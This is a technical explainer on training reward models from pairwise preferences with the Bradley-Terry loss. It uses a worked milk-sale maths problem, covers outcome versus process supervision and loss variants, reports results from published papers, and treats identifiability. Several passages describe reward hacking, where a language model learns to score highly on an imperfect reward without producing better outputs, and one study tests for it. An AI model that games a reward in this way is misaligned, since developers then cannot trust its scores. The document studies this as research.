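# Training reward models on pairwise preferences, with step-level and whole-output data

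## Reward models, reasoning steps and final outcomes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and all or part of a language model's output, and returns a score meant to reflect the output's quality. Developers use this score to choose between outputs and to train the language model further. To train a reward model, they usually collect pairs of outputs to the same prompt, label the better output in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected", and adjust the network until chosen outputs tend to score higher than rejected ones. The training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that one item beats another is the logistic function of its score minus the other's.

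A preference pair can compare two complete outputs or two candidates for a single reasoning step, and some training sets contain both kinds. The same loss works on either, so it is easy to overlook that they measure different things.

### Prompts, outputs and steps

A prompt is the text given to a language model, such as a question, an instruction or a whole conversation so far. The output is the text the model generates in response, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Models do better on problems that take several steps when they write out their working before the answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model to answer grade-school maths problems directly, and it solved 5.2% of them. It solved 20.6% when it wrote a full solution first.

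A reasoning step is one stage of the working. Formatting mostly determines where one step ends and the next begins. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a step as a chunk of tokens separated from the next chunk by a special delimiter. In practice the delimiter is often a line break. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used line breaks in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, where the last line of each solution held the final answer. A prefix is the prompt together with the steps written so far.

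### Why anyone needs a learned score

Sometimes a program can compute quality directly. All the grade-school problems above have whole-number answers, so a string comparison with the reference answer is enough to check whether the model's answer is correct.

Most tasks have no automatic check for success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and training on a simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. People can recognise a good result, but asking them to rate everything is impractical when training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a modest number of human judgements,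 trained a network to predict them, and used its predictions for the rest.

Maths is only partly an exception. The string comparison needs a reference answer, which exists for training problems but not for a new problem that somebody wants solved. It also doesn't check the working. Uesato and colleagues had no reliable program for checking intermediate steps, so they paid people to do it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did the same on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

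Once a reward model exists, its score has three main uses.

- **Best-of-N selection.** The language model generates N outputs and the system keeps the one that scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used 100 candidates per problem; accuracy rose up to about 400 and then began to fall, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the scorer.
- **Search over partial solutions.** If the reward model can score a prefix, a search procedure can drop a bad line of reasoning before the model finishes it. In one of their training methods, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best-scoring one, and repeated this until a final answer appeared.
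- **Reinforcement learning.** The language model generates an output, the score serves as its reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT this way, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, since hard optimisation against an imperfect score exploits its flaws.

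### One problem, three solutions

One problem from GSM8K, the dataset that Cobbe and colleagues released, can illustrate the different kinds of training data. A dairy farmer got 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning and 82 gallons yesterday evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. She sold some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. How much money did she take in?

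Solution A below follows the dataset's own answer. Solutions B and C are invented, to illustrate two ways of going wrong.

| Step | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Milk this morning | 68 − 18 = 50 | 68 − 18 = 50 | 68 − 18 = 50 |
| 2. Total milk | 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 | 68 + 82 = 150 | 68 + 82 + 50 = 210 |
| 3. Milk sold | 200 − 24 = 176 | 150 − 24 = 126 | 210 − 24 = 176 |
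| 4. Money taken in | 176 × 3.50 = 616 | 126 × 3.50 = 441 | 176 × 3.50 = 616 |

Solution B omits this morning's milk in step 2 and reaches 441. Solution C has an addition error in step 2 and a subtraction error in step 3, but the errors cancel and its final answer is correct.

A **whole-output label** is a single mark for the complete solution. If the mark depends only on the final answer, A and C are marked correct and B incorrect. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their data this way and noted that it marks flawed solutions like C as correct.

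A **step label** marks one step. Step 2 of Solution B gets a negative label, but step 3 is harder to label because its subtraction is correct and its starting number is wrong. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first step with a major mistake, then labelled that step and everything after it incorrect, so their label records whether the steps so far are correct. Lightman and colleagues let annotators mark a step positive, negative or neutral, and trained only on the labels up to the first mistake. Neutral covers steps that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but unhelpful. Under both methods, Solution C fails at step 2, even though its final answer is correct.

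A program can also label steps without human annotators. It takes the first part of a solution, has a language model finish it many times, and counts how often the model reaches the correct answer. That fraction estimates the partial solution's probability of success, which some papers call its Q-value. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several projects that label steps this way to avoid the cost of human annotation. The estimate depends on which model finishes the solution, so it isn't quite the same as a human judgment of the step.

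A **whole-output pair** consists of the problem, Solution A as the chosen output and Solution B as the rejected one. The two solutions differ in steps 2, 3 and 4, but the pair doesn't show where B went wrong. Solutions A and C can't form a pair on final correctness, because both reach 616. A person asked which is better overall would presumably choose A, and that choice would also make a valid whole-output pair. The term therefore covers comparisons by final correctness and by overall preference, which can disagree.

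A **step-level pair** consists of two candidate next steps that follow the same prefix. Here the prefix is the problem plus "68 − 18 = 50", the chosen step is "68 + 82 + 50 = 200", and the rejected step is "68 + 82 = 150". Nothing comes after either step, so the preference can only be about that one step.

### Kinds of supervision and kinds of loss

An outcome reward model learns from labels of complete outputs, usually whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model learns to score each intermediate step or prefix. Originally, both kinds gave a score after every step. Uesato and colleagues built each as a language model that predicts the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each step, and the two differed in their training labels. On Solution B, their outcome reward model would train on "incorrect" after all four steps, including the faultless first one, because the final answer,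 441, is wrong. Their process reward model would train on "correct" after step 1 and "incorrect" from step 2 onwards.

Ranking complete solutions with a process reward model requires combining its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. Four steps at 0.95 each would give a solution score of about 0.81.

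Outcome and process supervision differ in what the labels are about. The loss, which determines how training uses those labels to update the network, is a separate choice, and Bradley-Terry is one option. A pointwise loss, such as binary cross-entropy, fits one label at a time. Cobbe et al., Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. all trained their reward models this way. The Bradley-Terry loss compares two items and depends only on the score gap, which is the chosen item's score minus the rejected item's.

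Pairwise losses can be applied to whole solutions or to individual steps. *AceMath* (2024), which describes a family of maths models, takes six solutions per problem and compares each correct one with each incorrect one, so a problem with two correct solutions yields eight comparisons. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) includes a version of the pairwise loss for two candidate steps, using success probabilities estimated by sampling instead of human preferences.

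| | Pointwise loss | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-output supervision | Does this solution reach the right answer? (Cobbe and colleagues) | Which of these two solutions is correct? (*AceMath*) |
| Step supervision | Is this step correct? (Lightman and colleagues) | Which of these two next steps is better? (*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*) |

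The literature uses these terms less consistently than this table does. *AceMath* calls its method an "outcome reward approach", and many readers would call the result an outcome reward model (ORM). Lambert concludes in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, that a model trained this way, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, is "technically not an ORM" but a Bradley-Terry model.

A pointwise outcome reward model that gives Solution A a score of 0.9 is estimating a 90% chance that the answer is right. A Bradley-Terry model might give Solution A a score of 3.2, which is meaningful only when compared with the score of another solution to the same problem.

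### How the field got here

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better one, which in some domains people found easier than giving a numerical score. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers on right and wrong final answers, which helped roughly as much as making the language model 30 times larger. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank four to nine outputs per prompt and split each ranking into pairs; people preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year Uesato and colleagues introduced the names for outcome- and process-supervised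 reward models and compared them on grade-school maths. Lightman and colleagues moved to harder competition problems in 2023 and released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels. Preference modelling thus developed around pairs and maths verification around individual labels, which probably explains much of the confusion over names.

### Reward models in 2026

Reinforcement learning for maths and code can now often do without a learned reward, because a program checks the answer or runs the tests. Learned rewards are still used where no such check exists. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a post-training recipe developed at Amazon that uses both kinds of reward. Its reinforcement learning begins with maths and code, where the rewards are hardest to game. The preference reward comes last because it is the easiest to exploit, and this order minimises the time the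 model spends optimising against it. The final stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

Researchers also continue to train new reward models on pairs. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) trains small language models, of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, on pairs of responses from AI maths tutors, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The method is also used for images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes models that score generated images as typically trained on pairwise human preferences with the same loss.

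## The Bradley-Terry loss and how a reward model is trained with it

### From strengths to a loss

Bradley and Terry gave every item a positive number p, its strength. The probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Strengths of 30 and 10 give the same prediction, because only the ratio matters.

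A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so a reward model works with a score r and defines the strength as p = exp(r). Substituting this gives:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The preference probability is now written in terms of the difference between scores instead of the ratio of strengths.

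Training then looks for the network parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. If the pairs are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Some papers write this loss as log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which is the same function. Lambert points out that the logarithm has to be taken before averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different objective. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss on a pair is 4.6 if the model gave the labelled preference a probability of 1%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%.

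The Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on score differences. Ordinary logistic regression computes a weighted sum of an item's features and passes it through σ to get the probability of a "yes". Here, σ takes the score gap and gives the probability that the chosen output wins. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this reading of the model to Bockenholt in 1988, and the idea of computing an item's ability from its features to Springall in 1973. A reward model takes Springall's idea much further by using features that a language model extracts from the text. The older statistical theory doesn't carry over directly, because in a tournament each player has a separate ability and plays many matches, whereas a single network has to score every output to every prompt, and most outputs appear in only a few comparisons.

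### Which pairs drive learning

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), where σ(gap) is the probability the model gave to the recorded label. Each update pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, and the lower that probability, the stronger the push.

In the milk problem, Solution A was chosen over Solution B. If the network scores A at 3.2 and B at 2.3, the gap is +0.9. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −0.9.

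| Score gap | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| +0.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.9 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 0.71 |

The gradient for the misranked pair, with a gap of −0.9, is about 40 times as large as the gradient for the pair with a gap of +4. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs that it ranks wrongly or can barely separate. The gradient with respect to the gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so one badly misranked pair can't dominate a batch as it could under squared error.

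For the network's parameters, the chain rule gives:

gradient of the loss = −(1 − σ(gap)) × (gradient of r(chosen) − gradient of r(rejected))

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. If a feature takes the same value in both outputs, its contributions to the scores cancel, and the pair provides no information about how much that feature should count.

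People who build preference datasets therefore look for difficult pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of NVIDIA reasoning models and the reward model used in one stage of their training. For some of the pairs, the researchers took the good response from a weaker language model and the bad one from a stronger model. They made the stronger model's response bad by giving it a slightly off-topic rewrite of the prompt. They write that the pairs would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart. They also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this didn't work.

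Wrong labels can also strongly influence training. Suppose the network correctly scores one output 4 points above another, but the annotator chose the wrong one. The recorded gap is then −4 and the gradient is 0.98, close to the maximum. Annotators are most likely to make such errors when the two outputs are close in quality. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, breaks down reward-model accuracy by how strongly annotators preferred the winner. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". The annotators also agreed with each other less on similar responses, so the pairs with the most influence on training tend to have the least reliable labels.

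Removing examples that annotators disagree about can make a reward model more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge most pairs. They dropped the 10% of tasks where even the three closest judgments were far apart, and the pairs whose average judgment rounded to no preference. Putting the high-disagreement tasks back into training lowered accuracy from 93.7 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

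### What the gap means when judges disagree

Suppose several judges compare the same two outputs and a fraction q of them prefer A. Each vote counts as one training pair, so the average loss is:

−q log σ(gap) − (1 − q) log σ(−gap)

where the gap is A's score minus B's. The derivative is σ(gap) − q, which is zero when the predicted probability equals the share of votes. Solving for the gap gives:

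gap = ln(q / (1 − q))

The best-fitting gap between the scores of two outputs is the log-odds of the votes. If three judges out of four prefer A, that gap is ln 3, about 1.10. At this gap, each of the three votes for A contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.25 toward a larger gap, and the one vote for B contributes 0.75 toward a smaller one, so they cancel. The average loss is then 0.56, the lowest that any scores can achieve on these votes. A loss well above zero at the end of training may therefore just mean that the judges disagreed.

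Ouyang and colleagues also interpret the score difference as the log-odds that a human labeller will prefer one response to the other. Their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the correct score difference was probably small for many pairs.

If all four judges prefer A, no finite gap minimizes the loss, because a wider gap always lowers it further. Statisticians can fix this by adding fractional wins and losses to every matchup, as *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes. Adding half a win for each side would turn 4–0 into 4.5–0.5 and make the best gap ln 9, about 2.2.

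In a dataset with one label per pair, every pair is unanimous. The reward gaps still stay finite in practice, partly because training is short and partly because the network can't set each gap separately. Two similar pairs with opposite labels therefore affect training much like a single pair with split labels.

### A training run, step by step

1. Start from a trained language model, the backbone. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that they had already fine-tuned. They avoided the 175-billion-parameter version partly because its reward-model training could be unstable. Meta started from a checkpoint of the Llama 2 chat model, so that the reward model would know what the chat model knows. A mismatch in knowledge could lead it to favour hallucinations.

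2. Replace the final layer. A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its hidden state, the list of numbers representing the text so far, into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model has a small linear layer there instead, called a scalar head, which turns the hidden state into a single number.

3. Join the prompt to the chosen output and, separately, to the rejected output. Run the same network on both sequences. This takes two forward passes per pair, and neither pass has access to the other output.

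4. Read the scalar head at the last real token of each sequence, ignoring any padding. In these models a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last position is the only one that can reflect the whole output. For a step-level pair, the sequence simply stops at the end of the candidate step.

5. Subtract the rejected score from the chosen score, compute the loss, average it over the batch and update the parameters.

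6. Go through the dataset once. On held-out pairs, check how often the chosen output gets the higher score.

After training, the model can score a single output on its own. Another design takes both outputs together and classifies which is better. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained both designs from Llama 3.1 70B for Meta's social chatbots. They used the single-output scorer as the reward in reinforcement learning and evaluated the results with both models. Evaluating with both makes it harder for a chatbot to score well by exploiting the flaws of one. They call the single-output scorer "pointwise", although they train it with the pairwise loss above.

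A single pass through the data, or epoch, is standard because reward models overfit quickly. Meta saw overfitting in Llama 2's reward models when it trained them for longer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that more than one epoch drastically raised the loss on held-out data. They had 6,766 training pairs in batches of 128, so their entire run was about 53 updates. Software defaults are worth checking. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the reward trainer in TRL, an open-source training library, defaults to three epochs and a learning rate of 0.0001. It also drops any pair in which either sequence exceeds a default limit of 1,024 tokens, which could remove a lot of reasoning data.

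In a recent example, Wang, Lee and colleagues trained the Nemotron-Cascade reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and added a linear layer on top of its last hidden layer. They trained for one epoch, or about 320 updates, using batches of 256, the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.000002. They also tried longer schedules, but one epoch worked best.

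The team chose the backbone by experiment. RewardBench accuracy rose from 92.0 with a 7-billion-parameter backbone to 95.2 with 72 billion parameters, and the smaller models' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality. A version of the large backbone already trained on about 15 million preferences learned faster at first but finished at 94.1. The newer Qwen3 reasoning models did worse than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. At 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 scored 46.4 in thinking mode and 91.7 with thinking switched off, compared with 93.2 for Qwen2.5. The team guesses that Qwen3's training focused on maths and code at the expense of general human preferences.

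RewardBench scores were only a rough guide to results in reinforcement learning. Reward models with low scores usually led to poor results, but the one with the highest score didn't always lead to the best ones.

Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues at IBM (*ToolRM*, 2025) used a similar recipe for reward models that judge calls to software tools. They trained Qwen2.5 backbones on 180,000 samples for one epoch, at a learning rate of 0.000001.

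### Changes to the basic loss

Ouyang and colleagues ran into a problem with correlated pairs. A labeller who ranks nine outputs to one prompt produces 36 pairs, and each output appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network met each output many times within a single epoch and overfitted. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element and averaging their losses. Each output then needs only one forward pass, whose score serves all of its pairs. Averaging also stops prompts with more outputs from dominating the training. (Step-level pairs cut from one solution can be correlated in much the same way.)

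In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators also edited the chosen response for some prompts to improve it, which gave three ranked responses. Meta put the prompt and all its responses, in random order, into a single sequence. This only approximates scoring the responses separately, but it made training more efficient with no loss of accuracy.

The basic loss also ignores how strongly a judge preferred the winner. Llama 2's annotators rated this on a four-point scale, and Meta used the ratings by subtracting a margin m inside the loss:

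loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

A stronger preference gets a larger margin, so the scores have to be further apart before the loss gets small. Meta found that this improved the helpfulness model, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. However, the gap between scores no longer equals the log-odds of the preference. If three out of four judges prefer A and every vote carries a margin of 1, the best-fitting gap is about 1.78 instead of 1.10, so part of the gap comes from the margin the developer chose.

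Margins also need a common scale when a reward model is trained on datasets with different rating scales. *UltraFeedback* (2023) trains on several such datasets, so it normalises the margins to between 0 and 1, and sets them to zero where a dataset has only rankings. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements as the data grew. Researchers are still working on how to use graded preferences, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) proposes a general framework for them.

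A centring penalty deals with a different gap in the loss. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) introduced the penalty for a practical reason. Its authors wanted to combine several reward models by taking, say, the lowest score that any of them gave, which is meaningless if each model has its own zero point. Their remedy adds a small term to the loss:

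η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

For scores of 3.2 and 2.3 and η = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.30, nearly as large as the loss. Moving the scores to +0.45 and −0.45 removes the penalty and keeps the gap at 0.9. TRL's documentation recommends 0.01 for η, and Agarwal and colleagues used that value. Ouyang and colleagues instead shifted all the scores by one constant after training so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. This cruder method fixes the overall level but not the differences between prompts.

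The Plackett-Luce model handles whole rankings directly. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best of all the outputs, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of each choice is the chosen output's strength divided by the total strength of the outputs left to choose from. If three outputs have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or 1/3. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

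Splitting the same ranking into three independent pairs gives 3/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 0.30. The figures differ because independent pairs allow circular results, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No ranking can produce these results, but here they have a combined probability of 20%. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) sets out this approach for reward learning, and the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used it.

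### Pairs, ratings, or both

Reward models can also be trained by regression. People rate each response on a scale, and the network learns to predict the ratings under squared error. Until October 2024, nobody could compare this fairly with pairwise training, because no public dataset had both kinds of label on the same responses, with each kind collected for its own training method. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then released one by adding preferences to HelpSteer2, which already had ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other attributes. The new labels record which of the two responses to each prompt people preferred and how strongly, from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better").

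Every version was trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using the ordinary loss, the margin loss, or a scaled loss. The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the preference strength, so a pair marked "much better" counts as if it appeared three times.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5 |
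| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then ordinary Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley-Terry with margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored about the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two approaches matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels, including preference strength.

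The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence, because chance alone can move a score by about half a point on a test of this size, and the team chose its checkpoints using RewardBench itself. The 1.2-point difference between the ordinary and scaled losses is harder to attribute to chance.

They attribute the margin's poor performance to its penalising correct rankings. If the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one and the annotator marked it "much better", the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary loss and 0.94 for the scaled one. The margin can therefore push the model away from correct predictions.

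Training on ratings first and preferences second worked best, probably because the two kinds of label contain different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Replacing the new preferences with pairs derived from the old ratings gave a RewardBench score of 92.9, no better than regression alone. Training on preferences first and ratings second gave 92.2. Extrapolating the parameters beyond the second stage produced the final model, which scored 94.1 and topped the leaderboard at the time.

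A year later the Nemotron-Cascade reward model passed that score with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It was trained on about twelve times as many pairs and had a different backbone. The result suggests that data and backbone can matter at least as much as the refinements in the table, but because both differed, it doesn't show that the ordinary loss is better.

Later work trains on preference pairs and ratings at the same time. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model with two heads on a shared backbone. One head outputs a single score and learns from preference pairs. The other learns by regression to predict ratings for several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. The total loss is the sum of the two heads' losses, so both kinds of data update the backbone. The pairs and the ratings can come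 from different prompts.

With a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 40,000 preference pairs, joint training raised the single score's RewardBench average from 64.2 to 71.0. The rating head gained more in some settings, rising from 66.0 to 79.9 on a 7-billion-parameter backbone. But in the 2-billion-parameter experiment, the jointly trained model scored 62.7 on the reasoning category, which covers maths and code, compared with 72.7 for a Bradley-Terry model with a margin.

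Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in reward hacking, where a language model learns to get high scores without producing better outputs. They tested for it with best-of-N selection, using up to 405 candidates per prompt and a larger reward model to score the selected outputs. When the test prompts resembled the training data, these scores fell as the number of candidates grew if an ordinary 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model picked the outputs, but kept rising if the jointly trained model did. The scoring model was itself a learned model of human preferences, so the test could miss any flaw that the scoring model shares with the models being tested.

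## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

### A free constant for every prompt

The centring penalty exists because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the level of the scores open. Both members of a pair answer the same prompt x, so any number C(x) added to every score for that prompt cancels:

(r(chosen) + C(x)) − (r(rejected) + C(x)) = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

−log σ(new gap) = −log σ(old gap)

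In the milk problem, scores of 103.2 for Solution A and 102.3 for Solution B give the same loss as 3.2 and 2.3. But with the higher scores, Solution B, which is wrong, could outscore the right answer to every other problem in the dataset.

Scores for different prompts may still fall in a similar range because the same network and final layer produce them all. But this similarity is a by-product of the architecture and starting parameters, and training on same-prompt pairs does not test it. In a purely linear scorer, for example, the weight on the prompt's length would stay at its starting value.

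Pairwise comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score for a given prompt. Best-of-N selection compares outputs to one prompt, so the constant cancels. In reinforcement learning, the constant shifts every policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best, though it can add noise if the algorithm compares rewards across prompts. The constant matters more when scores are held to a fixed threshold, such as keeping every training example that scores above 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using such scores for routing or safety checks. Reward models trained on pointwise labels don't have this problem, as *Helping or Herding?* points out, because each score is trained to match its own label.

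With step-level pairs, the two candidates share the whole prefix, so every prefix has its own free constant.

### When a best fit exists

Even for a single prompt, the comparisons may not determine the scores. Ernst Zermelo studied the same model in 1929, before Bradley and Terry, and Lester Ford did so in 1957. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits both with proving exactly when a unique best fit exists. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives Ford's condition that however you split the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. One set of finite scores then fits best, apart from the constant. If you draw an arrow from winner to loser for every comparison, the condition holds when you can follow the arrows from any item to any other.

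Suppose four judges compare W with X and prefer W by three votes to one. Four judges compare Y with Z and prefer Y by three to one. Nobody compares anything else. All of these scores fit equally well:

| W | X | Y | Z | Predicted chance that W beats Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 75% |
| 1.10 | 0 | 11.10 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 11.10 | 10 | 1.10 | 0 | 99.998% |

If W and X answer one prompt and Y and Z another, this is the per-prompt constant again. A single extra comparison doesn't determine it. If W beats Y once, W and X have a win over the other pair but have never lost to it, so the training loss keeps falling as the scores of W and X rise together. If Z also beats X, the condition holds.

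An item that always wins breaks the condition too. Suppose P always beats Q and R, while Q and R each win some games against each other. The loss on one of P's wins is 0.31 at a score gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. A higher score for P always fits better, so the score grows without bound. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to find such cases by following the arrows. If routes run both ways between two items, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a route runs only one way, one item's fitted probability of beating the other is 1, and if there is no route at all, any value fits. They add that when a fitting program hits its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some of the score estimates don't exist.

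### Why reward models work anyway

Preference data for language models typically fall far short of Ford's condition, because most outputs are compared only once. If every output appears in exactly one comparison, N outputs give N/2 comparisons, and the diagram is a set of separate arrows. The winner of each pair has then won its only comparison, and there is no basis for comparing outputs from different pairs.

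*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton) contrasts reward modeling with chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of competing models. One arena had 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. Estimating N separate scores requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. For 80,000 outputs, that is about 900,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors, while pairing each output once gives 40,000.

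Reward models avoid this problem because one set of parameters produces all 80,000 scores from features of the text. For example, a model might have a single weight w on a single feature, such as whether the answer is complete. Suppose it is trained on two outputs for each of four prompts, and each pair has one complete and one incomplete answer. If judges choose the complete answer in three pairs and the incomplete one in the fourth, the best-fitting w is ln 3, or about 1.10. This value is finite and unique, even though each output was compared with only one other. The model can also score a ninth output that nobody has compared.

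If judges had chosen the complete answer all four times, w would again grow without bound. The same happens to the weights whenever some setting of them ranks every training pair correctly. A large network may well have such a setting, so its scores stay finite partly because training is short.

Sun, Shen and Ton also prove that when small networks score fixed text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), the estimated score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding and that few pairs have one text that is almost certain to be preferred. If both responses in every training pair answer the same prompt, the result doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because any function of the prompt alone cancels in the score difference. Training most practical reward models also updates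 the underlying language model, which the proof doesn't cover.

Even when the comparisons yield finite rewards, those may not be the only reasonable ones. *Helping or Herding?* describes a test with 25 reward models per task and model size, built from five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. On held-out summary comparisons, the 3-billion-parameter models had similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The training pairs determined how to rank outputs like those in the training data, but the models generalized differently to other outputs.

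### One scale for everything

Sun, Shen and Ton set out one group of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every output has a fixed value. Each judge perceives that value plus a personal bias and picks the output that seems better. If the difference between a judge's biases on the two outputs follows a logistic distribution, the share of judges who prefer one output is σ of the difference in value. A normal distribution gives the Thurstone model, which has a similar curve. Critics have mostly questioned other assumptions, starting with the idea that a single number can describe an output's quality.

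If X beats Y two times out of three, and Y beats Z two times out of three, the model implies that X beats Z four times out of five, because the odds multiply. Groups of judges needn't follow this pattern. Suppose one judge ranks the outputs X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that no scores can fit these same probabilities. Score gaps around a loop must add up to zero, but these log-odds add up to 3 ln 2, about 2.08. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 for a model that knew the true probabilities, so the problem would be hard to see in a training curve.

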